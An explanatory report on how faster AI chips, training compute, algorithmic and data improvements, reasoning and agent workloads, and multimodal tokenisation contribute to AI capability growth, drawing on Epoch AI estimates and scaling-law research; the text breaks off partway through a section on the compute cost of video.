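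AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. A data centre needs roughly twice the power its chips use, because servers, networks and cooling use electricity too. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a company that has used up its power supply can add computing quickly only by installing chips that do more per watt. The table shows how much computing a one-gigawatt site could hold if half its power went to the chips.

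| Chip | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 714,000 | 0.71 million |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 357,000 | 0.90 million |
| Rubin, lower power figure | 1,800 W | 278,000 | 1.12 million |
| Rubin, higher power figure | 2,300 W | 217,000 | 0.88 million |

Rubin's peak 16-bit speed is 60% higher than the GB300's, but each chip also draws more power, so a site with limited power would gain at most 24%, and nothing if each Rubin chip draws 2,300 watts. At 4 bits, the same site would gain between 42% and 81%. Short number formats are therefore worth most to companies that cannot get more electricity.

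Electricity supply has not yet stopped AI data centres from growing. The computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The next large increase that Epoch AI lists is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million for the largest site in November 2026. If no other site passes Hyperion first, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months.

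Memory is another bottleneck. By August 2026 Nvidia had $160 billion in memory commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Shilov reports that rising costs have since led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. If chip prices rise, performance per dollar will grow more slowly, even with chips improving at the same rate.

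A training run can be too long, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and training methods by a factor of 3. Together, these increase what a developer gets from each dollar and each day of training by a factor of about 4.05 a year. If the release date is fixed, each month of delay brings better chips and methods but leaves less time to use them. The best length is then 1 ÷ ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months. An 18-month run ending on the same day would achieve about 70% as much, and a 12-month run would achieve 94%, so running a few months past the best length loses little.

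Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate, it will reach the length beyond which longer runs aren't worthwhile around May 2027, although Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If it then stopped growing, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers added chips faster. To keep compute growing 5 times a year while chip speed grows 1.41 times, they would need to increase the number of chips 3.5 times a year, compared with 2.5 times now.

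Even at 3.6 times a year, training compute would grow faster than the computing power of all chips sold, which grows 2.5 times a year. At those rates, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing would grow by about 40% a year, which cannot continue indefinitely. If growth in training compute eventually slowed to 2.5 times a year and performance per dollar still rose 49% a year, better chips would account for more than 40% of the growth.

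## How training compute turns into capability

Doubling the compute used to train a language model makes it better at predicting text and, on average, adds about 3 points to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models have gained about 14 points a year on this index since September 2024. Better algorithms and training data explain more of that progress than faster chips do. But these causes are hard to separate, because some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs and developers need a lot of compute to find them.

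The usual argument that faster chips lead to more capable models has three premises:

1. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error.
2. Models with lower prediction error do better on tasks.
3. Faster chips let developers use more compute in training.

The growth figures in the previous section support the third premise. If the other two are also true, a faster chip leads to a more capable model, provided the developer's methods and data stay the same.

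### More compute and lower error

The most widely used formula for loss, the measure of prediction error, comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after a model it introduced:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. The Chinchilla team estimated the constants from more than 400 training runs.

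Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C of about 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. At the best split between parameters and tokens, the second and third terms of the loss formula both shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)). The 2022 exponents were a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, so the combined exponent is 0.155. Doubling compute therefore cuts the reducible error (everything above E) by about 10%, since 2^(−0.155) is about 0.90.

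Those exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding in the published constants had made the fit worse. With their exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, doubling compute cuts the reducible error by about 12%. Their constants also imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used for the Chinchilla model. The 2022 constants had implied about 70, which contradicted that choice.

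For the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives:

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

With twice the compute, the last two terms would shrink to 0.072 and 0.066, for a loss of 1.956. The total loss would fall by less than 1%, because most of it is irreducible. Halving the reducible error would take about 50 times as much compute. Rubin trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300 in MLPerf, so replacing GB300s with the same number of Rubin chips and training for the same time would cut the reducible error by about 6% to 12%.

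*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in a popular shortcut for estimating the formula's exponents. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

Poorly chosen training settings can also hide scaling laws in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters under many settings, such as the size of each training step. The scaling law was not visible when they tried only 4 settings for each model size, but it was clear with 64 and accurate with 256.

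This work casts doubt on how precisely anyone can predict the drop in error from more compute, but not on the claim that more compute lowers error. Developers don't always use their compute to get the lowest error. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on more tokens because it will be cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter.

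### Lower error and better task scores

Progress on the tasks people use models for, such as answering questions and writing code, is less regular than progress in loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) analysed existing data on how task scores change as loss falls, and found that only 39% of cases closely fitted a linear trend. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

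A model's scores on individual tasks can move unevenly even as it improves overall. The 2026 paper on small-scale experiments relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size, design or training settings. The finding does not hold when the training data differs. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same compute on different data can score differently on the same task. Lower loss is therefore a good sign of higher capability when one developer scales up one training recipe, but a poor way to compare models from different developers.

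Scores still rise with compute across models from many developers. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, though the trend was noisier. Newer models also tended to have better methods and data, so compute may not account for the whole gain.

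### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the models' scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on the first and 59% on the second.

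Epoch AI fixed the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The index summarizes most of its benchmarks well, with a median correlation of 0.90 in Epoch AI's analysis, but it can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another.

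The method makes no assumption about compute, so any link between capability and compute has to come from the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) studied this link with an earlier version of the scale, comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The average gain, converted to the current scale, is about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 3 points for each doubling.

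The score gain from a tenfold increase in training compute varies between model families. Llama 2 70B used about ten times as much compute as Llama 2 7B and scores 15 points higher. Llama 3.1 405B used about 50 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B and scores 14 points higher, which is 8 points per tenfold increase.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a developer replaced every chip with one twice as fast and changed nothing else, it would gain about 3 points, or two to three months of progress at that pace.

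### Models and the chips that trained them

The table lists six models whose developers have published enough to estimate training compute as 6ND. For mixture-of-experts models, N includes only the parameters that each token uses. The figures on chips, parameters and tokens come from the developers' publications, and the release dates and ECI scores come from Epoch AI. The scores predate a change in the index's statistical method in November 2026.

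| Model | Release | Chips | Parameters per token | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | A100 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 114 (106–118) |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | A100 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 112 (104–119) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | H100 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | 115 (104–121) |
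| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | H100 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 (125–131) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | H800 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 (129–136) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | probably Blackwell | at most 550 billion | 20 trillion | at most 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 143 (141–145) |

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with 4-bit numbers, which suggests that the company used Blackwell chips. The compute figure for the model is an upper limit because it counts all the parameters.

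Models trained on newer chips generally score higher, but this doesn't show how much the chips contributed. The later models also had better data and algorithms, and several used more compute. Some pairs of models show how misleading the overall pattern can be:

- Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 8B used similar amounts of compute on different chip generations, and their scores are within 2 points of each other.
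- The two Llama 3.1 models used the same type of chip, but their scores are 14 points apart.
- Falcon 180B and DeepSeek-V3 used similar amounts of compute, but DeepSeek-V3 scores 21 points higher.

A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data with two generations of chips. Apart from rounding differences, the two models would be equally capable, but training on the newer chips would finish sooner or cost less. A chip generation therefore affects capability through the amount of compute a developer can afford. The table can't show how much compute each developer would have used with older chips.

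The table also leaves out the strongest models, because their developers don't publish such details. However, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher (150 versus 138). OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 and put more effort into the later stages of its training, including training it to reason at length.

### Better algorithms and data

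The main rival explanation for AI progress is that developers have learned to do more with the same compute. Researchers measure this as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, matching a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train last year takes 3 × 10²⁴ now. Many people call this algorithmic progress, although it includes gains from better data.

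Most estimates of algorithmic progress are between 3× and 10× a year. Ho and colleagues arrive at 6×, but their results range from 1× to 50× depending on which Llama family they use to measure the effect of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3× or 4×, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the literature and gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

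The highest estimate, about 60× per year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that a few inefficient models largely account for the result. Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a lot of compute for their capability, so later models could match them with less.

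Even the lower estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency exceed the growth in chip speed, which increases by a factor of about 1.41 a year. Researchers sometimes multiply compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for 13% of that growth. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, their share falls to 9%.

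These shares are rough because the efficiency estimates have serious weaknesses. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and they can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. Some small models also learn from the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Estimates that leave out the larger model's compute make the small model look more efficient than it is.

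Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment from September 2026 that combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newest dataset reduced the compute needed to reach the same score 12-fold, while the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, data and design multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the product of the two separate gains.

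The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, less than a millionth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed, so its results may not apply to frontier models. Small models have little room for useless information, so they may benefit more from careful data filtering. Newer designs may also help more at large scale, because many of them keep long training runs stable or save memory. Such a design can make a large run possible even if it saves no compute in a small one.

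### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms save proportionally more compute as training runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

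They then estimated how much efficiency improved between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between parameters and data, from the Chinchilla paper | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| All changes | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains depend on the scale of training and make up 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. In small training runs, all known improvements together made training less than 100 times more efficient. An earlier study estimated a gain of 22,000 times over the same period by assuming that efficiency improved at the same rate at every scale.

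Some of the apparently steady flow of new algorithms may therefore be a few old ones becoming more valuable as compute grows, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains. In that case, estimates of algorithmic progress count gains that also required more compute as purely algorithmic, and the 9–13% share for faster chips is too low. Those gains would slow if compute stopped growing.

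The evidence for this is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the trend to 100,000 times as much compute. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain if the measured difference in slope was off by 25%, but the pattern could change by more than that over so large an extrapolation. They also stopped at 2023 and did not test the effects of data or the later stages of training. Ho notes that models kept improving in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

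*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that use small training runs better, as university researchers already do to some extent.

### Compute for experiments

Developers also need compute to find better algorithms. Lourie, Cho and colleagues report that experiments rather than final training runs now account for most of the cost of developing a model. Some of those experiments have to be large. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas seem useless until someone tries them in a large model.

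*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests of several well-known algorithmic improvements on a 165-million-parameter model. Three of them, which work at any scale, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, gave no training gain at that size but became important once models were large enough for memory to be a problem.

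The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that experiments need frontier-scale compute. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outside researchers have.

The work on small-scale experiments partly supports Davidson. Models with 4 million parameters train in less than an hour on one GPU, so many universities can afford to try 256 settings. The team used this approach to find that one common arrangement of a transformer's layers works better as models grow, which had once taken the field years to establish. But small errors add up when researchers extrapolate to larger models, and the method covers changes to a model's design but not to its data.

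Faster chips help algorithmic progress as well as final training runs, because a developer with the same number of chips can run more experiments or larger ones. Nobody has measured how much this speeds up algorithmic progress, so estimates of the chips' contribution usually leave this effect out.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, seemed to show that chips mattered less than many people had assumed. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on export-limited H800s. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s, 11 times as many. DeepSeek-V3 scores 4 points higher on the ECI. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so DeepSeek-V3 may not be better, but it is at least comparable.

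This can be read as strong evidence that algorithms matter more than hardware. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, a smaller cache and 8-bit arithmetic, and it didn't need the best chips or many hours of chip time. If a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points, matching DeepSeek-V3's score with Meta's methods would have taken about 30 times as much compute as DeepSeek used. Export limits may have pushed DeepSeek to find these savings.

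The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B favors DeepSeek, however, because critics consider Llama inefficient for its capability and it does not use a mixture-of-experts design. Part of the 30-fold gap therefore reflects Meta's choices rather than new discoveries by DeepSeek.

On the other reading, DeepSeek-V3 shows how much algorithms depend on good hardware. The H800 is from the same generation as the H100 and has the same peak rate for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, though its links to other chips are slower. The run would have taken at least three times as many hours on A100s at the same utilisation, and A100s have no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale. The 2.788 million hours also cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to those methods.

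The second reading fits the details better, but the main finding of the first still holds. DeepSeek needed modern chips, but far fewer of them than Meta did. Josephson concludes that hardware limits slow a developer's progress but don't stop it. DeepSeek's later record is consistent with that conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149 on the ECI, about the level OpenAI reached with GPT-5 eight months earlier.

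## Reasoning and agents: compute spent while a model runs

Faster chips can make AI more capable even after training, because a model often does better on a task when it uses more compute. Developers have relied heavily on this since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best ECI score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that answer without reasoning first, according to Epoch AI. New chips have made the computing behind this faster rise much cheaper, though they did not start it.

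### How a model uses extra compute

A reasoning model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it writes, whether the token is part of the reasoning or the answer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, generating all 20,500 tokens takes 41 times as much compute as generating the answer alone.

Writing also takes far more time per token than reading. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an idealised calculation for a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the rack needs about 100 milliseconds to read all the prompts and 920 to write all the answers, which is more than 70 times as long per token.

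A model can also try a problem several times and keep the best answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 10%, ten tries give a 65% chance and thirty give 96%. This works only if there is a way to recognise the right answer, such as running tests on software, and if failures are partly random. More tries don't help a model that always solves the same 10% of tasks and always fails the other 90%.

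Agents use the most tokens. According to Nvidia, an agent makes dozens to hundreds of calls to a model for one task, and each call includes a longer history than the one before. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the final history is only 100,000 tokens long, but the 100 calls have about 5 million input tokens in total. The cache lets the chips avoid reprocessing most of that input, but it takes up memory.

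A chip produces far fewer tokens per second when each request carries a long history. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, a 40-fold drop for inputs 16 times as long. The estimate assumes that none of the input is cached, so the drop is smaller for agents that can reuse a cache.

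### Why reinforcement learning needs fast inference

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write new attempts at problems for every round of training. A round with 1,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt requires the model to write 160 million tokens.

By a rough calculation, one H100 running a model with 8 billion parameters would spend about two thirds of its time writing attempts and the rest training on them. The parameters take up 16 GB of the chip's 80 GB of memory. An unfinished attempt averages 5,000 tokens, and its cache takes up about 0.66 GB at 131 kilobytes per token, so about 98 attempts fit in the remaining 64 GB. To add one token to each attempt, the chip must read all 80 GB, which takes 24 milliseconds, so it can write at most about 4,100 tokens per second. At 40% utilisation, it can train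 on about 8,200 tokens per second, twice as many as it can write.

Doubling only the memory bandwidth of a new chip would make the whole round 1.5 times as fast, while doubling only its arithmetic speed would make the round only 1.2 times as fast. For ordinary training, which has no writing phase, arithmetic speed matters much more.

In practice, speed doesn't always rise in proportion to memory bandwidth. In MLPerf's reinforcement learning test, Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast as the GB300, despite having 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Part of the reason may be that a few very long attempts can leave most of the chips waiting for a round to finish.

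### What ten times more tokens would buy

The first step, from answering directly to reasoning, brings a large gain. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, built on DeepSeek-V3 and released less than a month after it, scores 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and the one that reasons scores 5.7 points higher than the one that answers directly. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 9 points, reasoning raised scores in these two cases as much as four to five times more training compute would.

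After that, the curve flattens. OpenAI sells some reasoning models in "Pro" versions that use more compute on each answer. The table compares their scores in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | ECI, standard version | ECI, Pro version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

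OpenAI launched o3-pro at ten times the price per token of o3, and GPT-5 Pro at twelve times the price of GPT-5. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, but these suggest that a Pro answer takes about ten times as much compute as a standard one. If new chips made tokens ten times cheaper, a customer could get Pro answers for today's price of standard ones. The average gain in the table is 1.5 points, or five to six weeks of progress at the current pace.

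How much a 1.5-point gain raises task success depends on the benchmark. On one of the steeper benchmarks in the index, with a slope of 0.21, it would raise a model's success rate from 50% to 58%, but a model already at 95% would rise only to 96%. Extra reasoning also tends to help less when the hard part of a task is seeing an image correctly.

The Pro version scores higher in all five pairs, but the two versions' uncertainty ranges overlap or touch in every pair, so no single gain is certain. The gains have grown with newer models. Newer models may make better use of extra compute, or the newer benchmarks in the index may have more tasks where it helps.

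Better training can reduce the number of tokens a model needs, and the gain can be as large as that from a new chip. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, lets developers set how much effort it puts into a task. At medium effort, it matched the earlier Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens, according to Scalac's *Last month in AI*. At the same price per token, that would cut a developer's bill for output by about three quarters.

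### The Inference Performance Index

FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also takes memory and communication between chips into account. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) explains that the index compares chips on the same workload and expresses their capacity in GB300-equivalents. For agents, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A GB300 in a rack of 72 linked chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a same-generation B300 in a group of eight.

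Memory can explain much of the 25-fold difference. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which leaves about 17 GB per chip for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB, which leaves about 280 GB per chip. An agent with a history of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB, so each H100 has room for about 4 such agents and each GB300 has room for about 62. Joining several H100 servers would narrow the gap, but the chips would then exchange data over a slower network.

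Operators can also relieve the memory shortage without buying new chips. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud company Nebius gave an eight-chip B300 server a shared store of flash memory for its caches. Nexithon Technologies reports that in the two companies' eight-hour test with coding agents, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens as with the chips' own memory alone. WEKA has an interest in this result, but there is a plausible explanation for it: without the extra store, 60% of the server's prompt-reading work was on text it had already processed.

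In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used the index and chip sales to calculate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in 8-bit compute accounts for 63% of the growth in agent capacity. The rest reflects a shift to chips with more memory and faster links.

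Anyone who tracks AI hardware only by FLOP/s will therefore underestimate how fast the capacity to run agents is growing. Total Processing Performance has the same weakness, so it understates how well chips with slow arithmetic but fast memory, such as the H20, can run agents.

### Lower prices, larger models or longer reasoning

A developer whose chips produce tokens at a tenth of the previous cost can cut prices, offer a larger model at the old price, or let the same model work longer on each task. Developers do all three, often in different products.

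The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year for the past three years (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The price-performance of chips has improved by a factor of only 1.49 a year, which would account for 16% of that fall on a logarithmic scale. If better memory and links improved agent capacity per dollar by a further factor of 1.8, hardware's share would be 38%. Most of the fall therefore came from better models and software, and perhaps from lower profit margins.

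**Larger models.** The chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 will have enough memory to run 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 30 to 60 million on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to estimates that Stewart summarises. A Fable 5 agent therefore needs 32 to 63 times as much memory. Fable 5 scores 13 points higher on the ECI than the April version of V4 Pro and 7 points higher than the August version. This is a gain of 4 to 9 points for each tenfold increase in memory, compared with 1.5 points from longer reasoning. The comparison is crude, since the two companies also train their models differently and a larger model costs more to train. But it suggests why a developer might use a gain in speed to run a larger model. For GPT-5, OpenAI chose longer reasoning over size.

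**Longer reasoning and agents.** The evidence is clearest for this use of compute. Long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial AI services, according to Quilici and colleagues, who date the change to late 2025. OpenAI's business customers have spent more on agents than on ChatGPT since April 2026. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each, and most of those tokens were probably input.

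Demand for running models may be growing faster than chип capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both by Google and across the industry, was growing about tenfold. Tokens processed can outgrow capacity for a while if operators fill idle chips, reuse more cached input or switch to smaller models. If the trends continue, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated supply at 0.5 to 20 billion output tokens per second and demand at 0.2 to 4 billion, so there may still have been plenty of spare capacity.

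### Did methods or chips cause the faster rise?

Critics can argue that reasoning, as a new method, would have raised scores on any hardware, and the timing supports them. Buyers had spent almost nothing on Blackwell chips by September 2024, so OpenAI must have built its first reasoning models on older chips. R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 also scored about 6 points higher than models of the same size, with no new chip generation in between.

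But a single change in method explains a one-time jump better than a steeper trend. In Epoch AI's data, the trend line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the line for other models when the first reasoning models came out. If both lines had continued to November 2026, they would have been about 21 points apart. The initial jump accounts for less than a quarter of that gap, so something must have kept improving afterwards.

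Epoch AI notes that more compute at run time, more reinforcement learning and the use of reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of each other, and that its data can't separate their effects. The first two need a growing supply of inference, which newer chips provide. Better training data and algorithms could also have steepened the capability trend, and no one has published a test that holds run-time compute fixed while the methods improve.

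The size and date of the speed-up are uncertain too. Another analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also found a smaller acceleration in October 2024 in the length of tasks AI agents can complete, but none on a measure based on unusual machine-learning problems. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the difference between its two trends could reflect when the models were released as much as whether they use reasoning.

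On balance, the critics are right about how the rise began, but they have not shown that it would have continued at the same pace on Hopper chips. If an H100 can serve only a twenty-fifth as many agents as a GB300, developers would have had to buy many more chips or use much less reinforcement learning and shorter reasoning.

The latest scores are higher still. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which stands at 169 in the revised index. Claude Fable 5.2's score is 6 points above the trend for reasoning models and at the upper edge of the range that Epoch AI considered likely. But a high score does not guarantee good work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organization gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own staff, none met the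 standard it expects of employees.

Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. If agents do help researchers find better methods, chips that run agents cheaply will have contributed too.

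## Models for images, video and sound

A minute of low-resolution video at two frames per second takes up about 7,800 tokens, roughly the same as 6,000 words of text. Models that read video therefore fill a chip's memory much sooner than models that read text. Image generators depend mostly on the chip's arithmetic speed. Longer reasoning has greatly raised scores on text, but it does little for a model that misreads a picture.

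### How pictures and sound become tokens

A language model can process an image after another network, called a vision encoder, turns the image into tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the steps for a family of models from Alibaba.

1. The encoder, which has about 400 million parameters in the larger models, turns each small square patch of the image into a list of numbers.
2. A smaller network merges each block of two by two neighbouring patches into one token.
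3. The language model reads these tokens together with the user's question. For video, a time such as "3.0 seconds" precedes each group of frames as ordinary text.

In this design, a larger image produces more tokens. Google instead lets developers choose a token budget. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models use about 1,120 tokens for an image by default, 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest. A video frame takes 70 or 280 tokens, and sound takes 25 tokens per second at every setting. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reports that Gemini reads one frame per second by default. A minute of video with sound therefore takes 60 × 70 + 60 × 25 = 5,700 tokens, or 18,300 at 280 tokens per frame.

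### The cost of one minute of video

Google doesn't give the pixel size behind those budgets, but *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how well models locate events in video, reports both frame size and token count for an earlier Qwen model. A 110-second video at about 320 by 320 pixels and two frames per second took up 14,336 tokens. The model merges frames in pairs, so the 220 frames became 110 pairs of about 130 tokens each, and each token covered about 28 by 28 pixels. One minute of video at these settings takes about 60 × 130 = 7,800 tokens.

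The memory needed depends on the model's cache. At the 131 kilobytes per token given earlier for a model with 32 layers, one minute needs about 1 GB. The table extends the calculation to sharper and smoother video, without sound.

| Resolution and frame rate | Tokens per minute | Cache per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 320 × 320, 2 frames per second | 7,800 | 1.0 GB |
| 1280 × 720, 2 frames per second | 70,500 | 9.2 GB |
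| 1280 × 720, 30 frames per second | 1.06 million | 139 GB |

One minute of ordinary high-definition video at full frame rate would not fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory. In practice, models process a few small frames per second and miss whatever happens between them.

The cache grows in proportion to the video's length, but the arithmetic grows faster. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so twice as many tokens need four times as many comparisons. For a model with P parameters and L layers that reads n tokens, the total is roughly:

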